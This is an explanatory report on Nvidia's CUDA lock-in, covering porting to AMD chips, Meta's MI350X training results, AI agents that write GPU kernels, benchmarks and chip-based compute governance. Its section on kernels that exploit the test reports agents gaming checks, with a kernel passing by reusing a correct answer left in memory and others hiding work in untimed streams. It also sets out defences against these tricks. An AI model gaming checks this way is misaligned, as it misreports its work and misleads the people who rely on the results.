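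Tom's Hardware reports that the translation clause has been in the toolkit's installed licence file since CUDA 11.6 and was absent from versions 11.4 and 11.5. The article suggests that Nvidia was targeting the translation program ZLUDA and Chinese GPU makers.

"Output" means what Nvidia's compiler produces, such as PTX and machine code. The clause does not mention source code, so it appears not to cover a company that translates its own CUDA source with AMD's tools. Converting a finished CUDA program's PTX to run on another chip is much closer to what the clause describes. It is unclear whether courts would enforce the clause, particularly in the European Union, where the law allows some decompilation to make programs work together.

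### Routes away from CUDA

| Route | What it replaces | Examples | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source translation | The CUDA language, compiler and libraries | AMD's HIP and ROCm | Tuning kernels for the new chip |
| Running CUDA code on another GPU | The compiler, or the application part of the driver | SCALE, ZLUDA | Finding substitutes for Nvidia's libraries, and tuning |
| Chip-neutral languages | CUDA C++ and its compiler | Triton, TileLang, Modular's Mojo | Choosing new settings for each chip |
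| Another complete platform | Everything below the framework | Google's XLA, Amazon's Neuron, Huawei's CANN | Rewriting special kernels, and often reshaping the model |

ROCm is AMD's counterpart to the CUDA platform, and HIP is its programming interface. AMD kept HIP so close to CUDA that the addition kernel from earlier needs no changes. In the host code, `cudaMalloc` becomes `hipMalloc` and `cudaMemcpy` becomes `hipMemcpy`. AMD's tools make these substitutions automatically, either by analysing the program with a compiler or by applying replacement rules to the text. AMD also replaces cuBLAS and NCCL with its own libraries, hipBLAS and RCCL.

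SCALE, a compiler from the British company Spectral Compute, turns CUDA source code directly into machine code for AMD GPUs, so a team can keep a single version of its program.

ZLUDA runs CUDA programs without their source code. It replaces `libcuda`, the part of Nvidia's driver that applications call, and translates a program's PTX when the program loads it. That could help someone run a commercial CUDA program on an AMD card. But ZLUDA cannot translate a program that contains only Nvidia machine code, and it has to redirect calls to cuBLAS and cuDNN to other libraries. Its users come closest to breaking Nvidia's translation clause. Intel and AMD each supported the project for a time. After AMD withdrew permission to publish the code it had paid for, ZLUDA's developer had to rebuild much of it.

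Like Triton and TileLang, Mojo, a language from the American company Modular, can target several makes of chip, but a kernel tuned for one chip may be slow on another. For example, a Triton kernel on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips may fetch four to seven slices of a matrix ahead of time. Zhang and colleagues found that about two worked best on AMD's MI350X, which has no equivalent of Nvidia's Tensor Memory Accelerator. More slices filled the MI350X's shared memory without hiding much more delay.

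DeepSeek has used TileLang to support Chinese chips. In September 2025, it released the kernels for its V3.2-Exp model in both TileLang and CUDA. Huawei supported the model on its Ascend chips the same day, with some of the kernels in TileLang. DeepSeek recommended the TileLang versions for research because they were easier to read, and the CUDA versions for high performance. TileLang made it easier to move the model's new operations to another chip, but it did not replace hand-tuned CUDA on Nvidia's chips. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Patel says that DeepSeek has since designed a model itself, V4, for both Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's chip.

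Google, Amazon and Huawei each have their own complete platform. Google's TPUs use a compiler called XLA, which takes a large part of a model's computation at once and plans how to run it. Developers write models for TPUs in JAX, Google's framework, or in PyTorch with additional software. Amazon's Neuron does a similar job for Trainium chips, as does Huawei's CANN for Ascend chips. Engineers who need custom kernels can write them in Pallas for TPUs or NKI for Trainium. Ordinary models may need few changes to run on these platforms, but a model that depends on custom CUDA kernels needs new kernels.

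The networks between the chips differ too. Patel explains that Nvidia's NVLink joins up to 72 GPUs through switches, so any GPU can reach any other directly. Google connects about 8,000 TPUs without switches, so data often has to pass through other chips on the way. Developers can design a model around either arrangement, but a model that sends data between many chips at every step may run well on one network and poorly on the other.

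### How Meta moved training to AMD

Meta had used AMD GPUs to run finished models since 2024 and had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Training was harder, because it puts more strain on the network and Meta's engineers run too many experiments to tune each one by hand. By 2026 Meta was training models on tens of thousands of MI350X GPUs. Zhang and colleagues believe theirs is the first report by such a large data-centre operator on production training with AMD GPUs. Of the paper's 58 authors, 12 are from AMD.

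The models choose which posts and advertisements people see. They look up stored lists of numbers, called embeddings, for users and items, and feed them through a neural network that predicts what a user will click. They use more varied kernels than language models do, with more irregular matrix sizes and more scattered memory access.

On paper, AMD's MI350X closely matches Nvidia's B200, with peak 16-bit performance of 2,300 TFLOP/s against 2,250 and the same memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s. AMD's translation tools got most CUDA code running with little manual work. But one translated model, which ranks posts, ran 1.5 times as fast after Meta redesigned its software and training settings, so the direct port had reached only about two-thirds of the chip's achievable speed.

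One reason was that AMD's equivalent of a warp, the wavefront, has 64 threads instead of 32. If a CUDA kernel gives each warp one row of 32 numbers, a direct port can leave half of every wavefront idle. In a kernel that collects rows from several embedding tables, Meta's engineers split each wavefront into two groups of 32 threads and gave each group its own row, which made the kernel 16 to 24 per cent faster.

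Another reason was the chip's layout. AMD builds the MI350X from eight smaller compute chips, each with a private L2 cache. When threads on different compute chips add to the same number in main memory, the caches have to coordinate every atomic operation. The researchers found that the MI350X could be more than ten times slower than the B200 on kernels with many such collisions.

A kernel that checks for invalid table entries had this problem. Every thread that found errors added its count to one shared total, which could mean about a million atomic operations for a batch of data. In the new version, the 1,024 threads of a block first combine their counts in shared memory:

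1. Half the threads each add another thread's count to their own, leaving 512 subtotals.
2. Half of those threads do the same, leaving 256.
3. After ten such steps, the block has a single total.
4. One thread adds this total to main memory.

This reduced the number of atomic operations from about a million to about a thousand. When 10 per cent of the entries were invalid, the running time fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds. With 20 per cent invalid, the MI350X running the new version was 1.75 times as fast as the B200, although the B200 apparently still ran the old one.

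Choosing tile sizes was also difficult. AMD's library used to rely on lists of settings that engineers had timed in advance, but a single recommendation model may contain thousands of matrix shapes. Meta and AMD instead used a program called Origami, which predicts the fastest tile size from the chip's specifications. Leaving out the time to start and finish a tile, its estimate is roughly

total time = ⌈tiles / compute units⌉ × ⌈*K* / *K*<sub>T</sub>⌉ × max(arithmetic time, memory time),

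where *K* is the inner dimension of the multiplication, *K*<sub>T</sub> is the depth of each slice, the last two times are for one slice, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 256 tiles that took two rounds on the B200 in the earlier example would take exactly one on the MI350X, which has 256 compute units, AMD's equivalent of SMs. Origami searches all the options in microseconds, and its choices reached 93 per cent of the speed that exhaustive timing achieved.

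Communication between GPUs needed similar changes. One method in Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, sends data in 128-byte units, but AMD's caches work in 64-byte lines and split each unit in two. A new version with 64-byte units doubled the speed of some exchanges. This and other changes brought AMD's communication library from half the speed of NCCL to within 10 to 15 per cent of it.

Meta also changed the models to suit the MI350X's larger memory, 288 GB against the B200's 180 GB. During training, a GPU reuses each layer's intermediate results to calculate how to adjust the weights. If they do not all fit in memory, it has to discard some and recalculate them. In a test with a small language model, the MI350X kept all the results in memory and processed 96.4 examples per second, while the B200 had to recalculate some and processed 71.5. The larger memory also allowed larger batches,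 which made one recommendation model about 50 per cent faster.

### The result and the remaining gap

Zhang and colleagues compared AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 on ten production models, using equal numbers of GPUs and equal batch sizes. The MI350X's geometric mean speed was 101.2 per cent of the B200's, with individual results ranging from 82 to 130 per cent. The MI350X was slower on six of the ten models but much faster on three of the other four.

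| Part of the work | Time on the MI350X compared with the B200 |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 30 to 70 per cent longer |
| Kernels from PyTorch's compiler | About the same for some models, up to 22 per cent longer for others |
| Embedding operations | Between 39 per cent shorter and 4 per cent longer |
| Hand-written Triton kernels | 6 to 52 per cent shorter |

The gap in matrix multiplication is partly a difference in hardware. The MI350X has no circuits for TF32, the tensor cores' format for 32-bit inputs. AMD's software imitates it with three 16-bit multiplications. One common method splits each number into a large part and a small correction, so that

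(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>)(*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>) ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub>,

and leaves out the tiny product of the two corrections. Three multiplications reduce the chip's peak from 2,300 to about 767 TFLOP/s, compared with 1,100 on the B200. This accounts for most of the shortfall on the slowest of the ten models. The rest of the gap comes from software, because cuBLAS handles irregular matrix shapes better than AMD's younger library. As more models switch to 16-bit or smaller formats, the hardware difference should matter less.

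Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts so it could cool the chips with air, although servers with this chip normally allow 1,000. It allowed the MI350X 1,000 watts. The AMD chips thus did about a quarter less work per watt of permitted power, and a B200 at its usual limit might have won the comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge Nvidia's lead in efficiency but say that electricity is a small part of total cost and that the MI350X is cheaper overall.

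The paper's evidence is also strongest for a kind of model that few other companies train at this scale. The jobs used 8 to 128 GPUs each, far fewer than a large language model needs. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs, but the paper gives no detailed speed comparison for those models. In a test on a small language model, kernels from PyTorch's compiler still ran 30 per cent slower on the MI350X than on the B200.

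### The MLPerf comparison

MLPerf Training, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. In June, MLCommons (2026) published results from 24 organisations and 13 types of chip. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the company's platform was the fastest in all seven tests and the only one entered in all of them. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) lists AMD entries in three of the tests.

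AMD's MI355X is a liquid-cooled relative of the MI350X, designed for 1,400 watts. AMD (2026) reports that it came within 5 per cent of the B200's performance when adapting a 70-billion-parameter language model to a new task, and within 6 per cent when training a smaller model from scratch. In seven months, AMD had made the chip 19 per cent faster on the larger model and 13 per cent faster on the smaller one, probably in part by using 4-bit numbers.

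But the B200 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product. Nvidia reports that its GB300 systems trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as its GB200 systems at the same scale. AMD's claim that a 512-GPU entry on its chips matched the scale of Nvidia's largest is true only for FLUX.1, an image generator, for which Nvidia's best listed result used 512 GPUs. For the large language model DeepSeek-V3, the fastest Nvidia system used 8,192 GPUs and finished in about two minutes.

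Companies choose which tests to enter, so AMD's absence from four of them does not prove that its chips would do badly, but it leaves unclear how well AMD's software performs on the largest models.

### Have the large buyers already left?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, often presents the installed base as CUDA's greatest strength. On this view, a competitor that copies the code still lacks the users and has to tune the libraries, the network and the chip together. Meta's experience supports the point about tuning, since its engineers had to change nearly every layer, including the models, to match a chip with similar specifications. Nvidia's wide MLPerf coverage is also consistent with this view. Chen (2026) writes in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance is spreading from training to running finished models,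 where switching should be easier.

The opposing case is that a few large buyers account for most AI compute and can afford to write software for whatever chip they like. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists some of their choices. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to buy AMD chips that will draw 6 gigawatts. Patel adds in the Sequoia Capital interview that Anthropic does most of its initial training on TPUs, and that the big laboratories long ago replaced much of the open-source software that smaller teams rely on.

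These examples show that the largest developers can work without CUDA, but not that most of them have left it. Google never depended on CUDA for Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta still use Nvidia GPUs alongside other chips, and an agreement to buy other chips doesn't show that they are in use yet. AI chips are also scarce, so a company may buy from several makers only because no single one can supply enough. For these buyers, CUDA affects the cost and delay of using another chip but does not prevent it.

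Smaller companies behave differently because they spend less on compute and so take longer to recover the cost of switching. Suppose that moving to another chip takes 50 engineers one year, costs $25 million and makes computing 10 per cent cheaper. A company that spends $5 billion a year on compute saves $500 million a year and recovers the cost in less than three weeks. A start-up that spends $5 million a year saves $500,000 a year and would need 50 years. The start-up's move would probably be simpler, and AI agents that translate and repair code can lower the cost for both, as they did at Meta. But the start-up would still have to test the result and deal with the kinds of failures that other customers have already found on Nvidia's chips.

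Small companies are also more likely to build on open models than to train their own. If Patel is right about how developers shape those models, many small companies would stay on Nvidia's chips even with free, perfect translation of CUDA code. He expects the same effect to help Google if it publishes excellent open models designed for TPUs, because users would find that the models run poorly on Nvidia GPUs and rent TPUs instead.

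## How far can AI systems write and port GPU code themselves?

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had gotten part of another Anthropic model running on AMD's MI355X in about three days, compared with the usual 6 to 12 months. Claude wrote or ported nearly all the GPU kernels. In *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Downing (2026) sees this as a threat to CUDA, because low-level code is much of what ties a model to Nvidia's chips.

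The figures come from a slide in the presentation for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which Anthropic (2026) began showing to investors on 10 November.

### What Claude moved to AMD's chip

A Chinese news report, 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), describes the limits of the result on the slide. The result applies only to prompt processing for a single Anthropic model, not to training, the rest of the work of running a model, or every optimisation. The port needed little human intervention and reached usable performance, which could still be well below what the chip can do.

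A language model first processes the whole prompt at once and then generates its answer one token at a time. Prompt processing and generation use the same weights but put different demands on the chip. Each 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes and takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. If the weights make up most of the data the chip has to fetch, the arithmetic intensity for *T* tokens is about

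2*T* FLOP / 2 bytes = *T* FLOP per byte.

The closely related MI350X needs to do about 288 FLOP per byte (2,300 / 8) to keep its matrix units busy. Processing a 2,000-token prompt far exceeds that. Generating one token for one user takes only 1 FLOP per byte, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Companies get around this by generating tokens for many users together, which requires more software to schedule requests and store each user's intermediate results. Generation therefore needs kernels tuned differently, which the three days did not include.

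Prompt processing alone can still be useful, because some companies run it on separate machines from generation. AMD chips could process the prompts and pass the intermediate results to other chips.

The comparison with 6 to 12 months overstates Claude's speed-up. According to IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026), that is how long it usually takes to prepare a new platform for inference, which means running finished models. Three days would be 60 to 120 times faster, but processing prompts for one model is a smaller job than preparing a whole platform. Anthropic also already ran Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so Mythos Preview probably had working versions to adapt and to check its results against.

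Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, described a similar port at an AMD event in July. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, one engineer connected Claude to a rack of MI355X chips, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend. Brown recalled a graph of the model's performance "going up and up and up". SemiAnalysis reports that Brown himself was using Claude. This may be the port on the slide.

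Anthropic was selling shares when it showed the slide, and it had a commercial relationship with AMD. The July agreement covered up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next-generation chips and an equity investment by AMD of up to $5 billion. The order is better evidence than the slide because Anthropic will have to run real work on those chips, starting in the first half of 2027. Anthropic also had experience with AMD hardware before ordering, since AMD describes the order as building on Anthropic's existing use of the MI355X.

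### How a kernel-writing agent works

An agent is an AI model that can run programs and act on the results. Kernels suit agents because a computer can check each attempt quickly. Porting suits them particularly well, because the old kernel specifies exactly what the new one has to calculate. A typical agent works in a loop:

1. It reads the original kernel and its tests, and writes a version for the new chip.
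2. It compiles this version and corrects any errors that the compiler reports.
3. It runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results.
4. If they agree, it times the new version and runs a profiler, a tool that reads the chip's counters, to find out what limits the speed.
5. It revises the code and tests it again, keeping the fastest correct version.

Suppose an agent ports a CUDA kernel that assigns each warp one row of 32 numbers. The new version compiles and gives the right answers on an AMD chip, but the profiler shows that half of each 64-thread wavefront is idle. The agent then assigns each wavefront two rows, much as Meta's engineers did by hand in the kernel Zhang and colleagues describe. If each round of testing and revision takes five minutes, an agent can do 864 rounds in three days, and other agents can work on other kernels at the same time.

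Comparing the results takes some care. Two correct kernels may round differently, so the test has to allow a small difference. It usually accepts a new result *x* in place of the old result *y* if

|*x* − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*|,

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* a relative one. If the tolerances are too tight, the agent throws away good kernels. If they are too loose, it keeps bad ones.

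Real projects spread their kernels over many files, which makes them harder to work on than a single function. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes an agent for such projects that plans its work, looks for the project's existing tests, and edits kernels across several files. It also uses a memory system and a database of expert knowledge. AMD reports improvements in HIP, Triton and FlyDSL, another kernel language, on both its data-centre and gaming GPUs.

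*KForge* (Sereda and colleagues, 2025) splits the loop between two agents, one that writes the program and another that interprets the profiler's measurements. Its developers tested it on Nvidia's CUDA and on Metal, Apple's platform for GPU programming. They found that showing the agent a working program for one platform substantially improved what it wrote for another. The large stock of existing CUDA code may therefore help Nvidia's competitors, since agents can use it as a reference.

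SemiAnalysis argues that AMD's software suits AI agents better than Nvidia's because AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent that finds a compiler bug while writing code for an AMD chip can read the compiler's source and fix the bug, whereas on an Nvidia chip it can only rearrange its own code until the closed-source `ptxas` produces something better.

### KernelBench and the fast_p score

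Anne Ouyang, Simon Guo and colleagues at Stanford University published *KernelBench*, the best-known test of how well AI models write GPU code, in 2025. It contains 250 PyTorch programs, of which 100 are single operations, 100 are short sequences of operations and 50 are whole neural networks. An AI model has to write a faster replacement for each. The test runs both programs on random inputs, compares their outputs and measures how long each takes.

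KernelBench combines correctness and speed in a score called fast<sub>p</sub>:

fast<sub>p</sub> = (tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch) / (all tasks).

Suppose a model attempts five tasks, with these results.

| Task | Are the results correct? | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2.4 times |
| B | Yes | 1.3 times |
| C | Yes | 0.7 times |
| D | No | 5 times |
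| E | The kernel does not compile | None |

Three of the five kernels are correct, so fast<sub>0</sub> is 60 per cent. Only A and B are both correct and faster than PyTorch, so fast<sub>1</sub> is 40 per cent. Of these, only A is more than twice as fast, so fast<sub>2</sub> is 20 per cent. Kernel D is fast but incorrect, so it doesn't count towards any of the scores. The scores also don't reflect how far a kernel exceeds the threshold. If A were 50 times as fast as PyTorch, all three would stay the same.

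The best models of early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks when they had a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1's fast<sub>1</sub> on the short sequences rose from 36 to 72 per cent when it could revise its code over several rounds using compiler errors, test results and profiler measurements. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. But the gain from feedback helps explain why developers now build agents instead of asking a model for a finished kernel.

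KernelBench uses fixed input sizes that its designers chose. When a company serves a language model, the sizes vary between requests, and some are much more common than others. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) therefore records operations and sizes from real serving work and tests new kernels on them. It can also insert the fastest kernels into widely used serving software, so engineers can measure whether the whole system gets faster.

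### Kernels that exploit the test

An agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps whichever scores best may end up with one that exploits a fault in the test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that it said made common AI operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers soon found that one of the agent's most prominent kernels was slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the agent had found a way around the correctness check.

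The trick relied on a correct answer left in memory. A test may calculate the correct answer, release the memory that holds it and then run the new kernel. PyTorch reuses released memory, so it may give the kernel the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing then passes the test with an extremely short run time.

Kernels can fool speed tests too. GPU work is asynchronous, so a kernel can put its calculations into a stream that the timer does not wait for, and seem to finish immediately. CUDA-L1, a 2025 paper on a system that trained a model to write kernels by rewarding speed, reports this exploit in about a third of the system's solutions to KernelBench's 250 tasks.

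Some shortcuts are mathematically valid but useless. One KernelBench task multiplies matrices and keeps only the largest number in each row. It then subtracts the row's average and applies a function that leaves zero unchanged. Since each row has only one number left, which equals its own average, the result is always zero. A kernel can skip the multiplication and write zeros. Lower precision is harder to judge. Rounding 32-bit inputs to 16 bits doubles the peak speed of a B200's tensor cores, and the result will pass a test with a loose tolerance. Rounding is sensible for some neural networks, but the agent has then solved an easier problem than the one in the test.

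Engineers can block the known tricks by filling the output memory with meaningless numbers before each run, stopping the clock only after the chip has finished all its work, and testing with inputs and shapes that the agent has not seen. They can also check the measured time against the roofline. A 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication with 32-bit inputs takes at least 0.12 milliseconds on a B200. A time of 0.01 milliseconds would mean 13,700 TFLOP/s, more than twelve times the chip's peak, so the kernel cannot have done all the work.

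These exploits are less of a worry for a port such as Anthropic's. Anthropic's engineers could run the same prompts through the model on another company's chip and compare the outputs. A kernel that did nothing would ruin the model's outputs, so the comparison would reveal it, but could miss a kernel that fails only on rare inputs.

### Weak baselines

A real speed-up may still mean little if the original program was slow. Suppose a program doubles every number in a long list, adds one to each, and then replaces negative results with zero. By default, PyTorch runs three kernels, each of which reads the list from main memory and writes it back, for six passes in total. A single kernel that does all three steps needs only two passes, so it can be about three times as fast. If an AI model writes this kernel, it will run faster than PyTorch's default, but `torch.compile` makes the same improvement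 automatically.

Beating cuBLAS at a large matrix multiplication is much harder. In the test by Yadav and colleagues, cuBLAS was over 40 per cent faster than Triton, so an agent could make that Triton kernel 30 per cent faster and it would still be slower than cuBLAS. A benchmark therefore has to compare new kernels with the best code a company could otherwise run, which for many operations is Nvidia's library.

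Porting needs a different baseline because AMD's chip cannot run cuBLAS. A company wants to know how the port compares with AMD's own libraries and with the cost of doing the same work on an Nvidia chip. Anthropic's "usable" level of performance doesn't establish either. If a port takes three days but needs twice as many chips, a company with a large chip budget would spend far more on extra hardware than it saved on engineers.

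### How much one kernel can speed up a whole model

A new kernel speeds up only the part of the work that it performs. If that part takes up a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose an agent doubles the speed of a kernel that accounts for 30 per cent of a model's running time. The kernel now takes 15 per cent of the original total, and everything else still takes 70 per cent. The model therefore runs in 85 per cent of its original time, which makes it about 1.18 times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the model would be only about 1.43 times as fast.

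| Kernel's share of the running time | Kernel twice as fast | Kernel ten times as fast | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

A large speedup on a rarely used operation is therefore worth less than a small one in matrix multiplication. An agent can improve many kernels one after another, but gains are harder to find in kernels that experts have already spent years optimizing.

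The same arithmetic makes ports fragile. If a kernel that takes 5 per cent of the time on an Nvidia chip runs ten times slower after the move, and everything else runs at the same speed, the whole job takes 1.45 times as long (0.95 + 0.5). A port therefore has to avoid slow kernels everywhere, even in parts of the model that nobody used to worry about. Meta had this problem with its kernel for invalid table entries. Agents could be especially helpful here, because they can tune dozens of minor kernels that would not be worth an engineer's time.

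### A CUDA-like stack in ten hours

Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the start-up Infinity, makes a bolder claim than Anthropic's. He told Business Insider that Infinity had used coding agents to build CUDA-like software for the chip start-up D-Matrix in ten hours, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. He sees this as proof that competitors are breaking through one of Nvidia's main defences.

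"CUDA-like" could mean anything from a compiler with a few working kernels to a complete set of fast, reliable libraries. Agents can plausibly produce such a compiler in ten hours, especially if they adapt open-source ones. The libraries would need far more testing than ten hours allows. Even Nvidia took several releases to fix the faulty matrix routine in cuBLAS. If a fault affects one matrix shape in a thousand, a test of 100 random shapes has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, because 0.999<sup>100</sup> is about 0.90. Engineers would have to test about 3,000 random shapes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and then do the same for other operations and number formats.

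Bing Xu, who founded the AI software company INT21, thinks checking code is now the main bottleneck because agents can write so much of it so quickly. He argues that CUDA has the most extensive tools for checking code and that agents will work better on it, which would make those tools Nvidia's next advantage. Xu worked at Nvidia until April 2026, after selling it his previous company.

Chris Lattner, the chief executive of Modular, calls the excitement partly justified but badly exaggerated. He says that writing code takes little work compared with optimising it for production, and that agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from. Modular sells software that lets programs run on different chips, so it would face new competition if agents could build such software cheaply. Lattner's point about scarce examples seems weaker after the MI355X port, in which Claude wrote nearly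 all the kernels. The port is more consistent with his point about production, because it stopped well short of a complete production system.

### What this means for lock-in

| What ties developers to CUDA | What agents can change | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Existing CUDA code | They can translate and tune it much more cheaply | The need to test the result |
| Nvidia's libraries | They can write kernels for the shapes a company uses | Years of fixes for rare cases |
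| Programmers' skills | A team needs fewer experts in each chip | The need for someone who can judge the results |
| Debugging and monitoring tools | They can help write new ones | Experience of failures in large clusters |
| Models shaped for Nvidia's chips | They can reduce some of the waste | Layer sizes fixed when the model was trained |
| NVLink and other networks | They can write better communication code | The physical connections between chips |
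| Installed base | Nothing directly | The GPUs that people already own |

According to 凤凰网科技, internal Amazon documents describe CUDA as a main obstacle to adoption of Amazon's AI chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says that coding agents and the TileLang language have made AI software easier to develop. AMD has started a multi-year collaboration with Anthropic in which their engineers will use Claude to speed up AMD's software development.

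The network is a harder problem. IT之家 points out that Nvidia has closely integrated NCCL with its NVLink and InfiniBand hardware. An agent can rewrite NCCL for another network, but it can't give that network more bandwidth. It also can't fix faulty hardware. SemiAnalysis attributes Microsoft's decision to drop AMD after the MI300X partly to unreliable memory chips and partly to poor software, which agents could have helped improve. Microsoft has since announced that it will use AMD's newer MI455X.

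A company also risks breaching Nvidia's translation clause if it converts compiled CUDA programs to run on another chip, whether an agent or its engineers do the work.

Amdahl's law applies to engineering costs as well. In the earlier example, moving to another chip costs $25 million and makes computing 10 per cent cheaper. Suppose that 60 per cent of that cost goes to writing and tuning code, and 40 per cent to testing and operations. If agents did all the coding for free, the move would still cost $10 million. A start-up that spends $5 million a year on compute would need 20 years to recover that, instead of 50. If agents also took over nine-tenths of the testing and operations, the cost would fall to $1 million and the start-up would recover it in two years. Cheaper coding alone mostly helps companies that could already afford to move. Smaller companies will gain much more once agents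 can also test and maintain their code, or once someone else publishes a port that they can use.

凤凰网科技, citing Ankit Patel, Nvidia's vice-president for the developer ecosystem, reports that Nvidia also uses coding agents to speed up CUDA's development and test it on a larger scale. Xu therefore expects the outcome to depend on whether competitors catch up faster than Nvidia moves ahead. Competitors probably have more to gain on existing chips. In Yadav and colleagues' test, cuBLAS already reached 68 per cent of the B200's peak, so better software could make that multiplication at most about 1.5 times as fast. AMD's younger library has more slow cases left to fix. Nvidia has the advantage on new chips because it knows the design first and can have agents write and test kernels long before anyone else can buy the hardware.

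## Which proposed controls on AI chips depend on this software?

Ansari's survey covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI compute. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six let an outsider verify a claim about them, and seven enforce a rule. Ansari rates each one as deployable now, near-term (it needs engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative.

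Eight of the 20 proposed controls can work without any special function on the chip. They include cloud billing records, identity checks on customers, export controls and physical inspections. Eleven have at least one version that needs the chip to perform a task, such as signing a report or checking a licence. Workload classification, which means working out what kind of job a chip is running, can be done with or without such a function.

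The chip-based proposals rely mostly on the driver, the firmware, and circuits that only Nvidia can add to its chips. They make little use of CUDA's programming language or matrix libraries, which users can replace.

Treaty proposals rarely depend on the chip alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification, four include kill switches, and three include licences enforced by firmware.

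### Workload classification

Many proposed rules apply to training but not to inference, so a regulator needs to tell them apart. A classifier does this from physical measurements, without access to the customer's code or data:

1. Software reads the GPU's sensors at regular intervals.
2. It cuts the readings into short windows and calculates summaries, such as the average power draw and how much it varies.
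3. A statistical model, which has learned from labelled examples, estimates the probability that each window comes from training.
4. If the probability stays high, the cloud company or regulator investigates.

Ansari rates classification as deployable in clouds whose customers cooperate, and cites 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model architectures. The original experiment did not test whether training can be distinguished from other work, because every job in it trained a neural network. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published sensor records of 3,430 jobs, which the researchers had run and labelled themselves on a university supercomputer with Nvidia V100 GPUs. The jobs covered 26 versions of networks from ten families.

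Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then trained classifiers on seven readings, including power, temperature and memory use. More than 95 per cent of the time, their best classifiers correctly identified which network a job was training. But the data contained no inference, weather simulation or graphics, so the experiment could not test whether a classifier can tell training from other work. The test may also have been too easy, because recordings of the same job could end up in both the training and test sets. Many jobs used several GPUs and so produced several recordings, and the researchers split the 19,481 recordings between the two sets at random.

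Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether GPU telemetry could show regulators that a chip is being used for training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Once a second, the researchers read nine values through NVML, a management library that comes with Nvidia's driver. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows as training or not, and no run was used both to build the classifier and to test it. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads that were not in the data used to build it.

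Training leaves a physical trace because it takes more computation per token than inference. Inference needs only a forward pass through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token.

Even 98 per cent accuracy can produce many false alarms. The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. If 100 out of 10,000 windows were training, it would flag about 99 of them and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alarms would be false. Because large training runs last for weeks, a regulator could wait for hundreds of alarms in a row before acting. That would filter out random errors, but not a legitimate job that resembles training from start to finish.

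For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, recommends combining classifiers with other evidence. The cloud company would check the customer's identity, ask what the hardware is for, compare the answer with the classifier's result and follow up on unclear cases.

NVML readings depend on Nvidia's driver, but not on whether the customer uses PyTorch, Triton or hand-written CUDA. A regulator can rely on them only if nobody alters the values before they arrive. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring untrusted operators would require protected counters, signed readings and monitoring software that the operator cannot replace. Nvidia would have to provide at least the protected counters.

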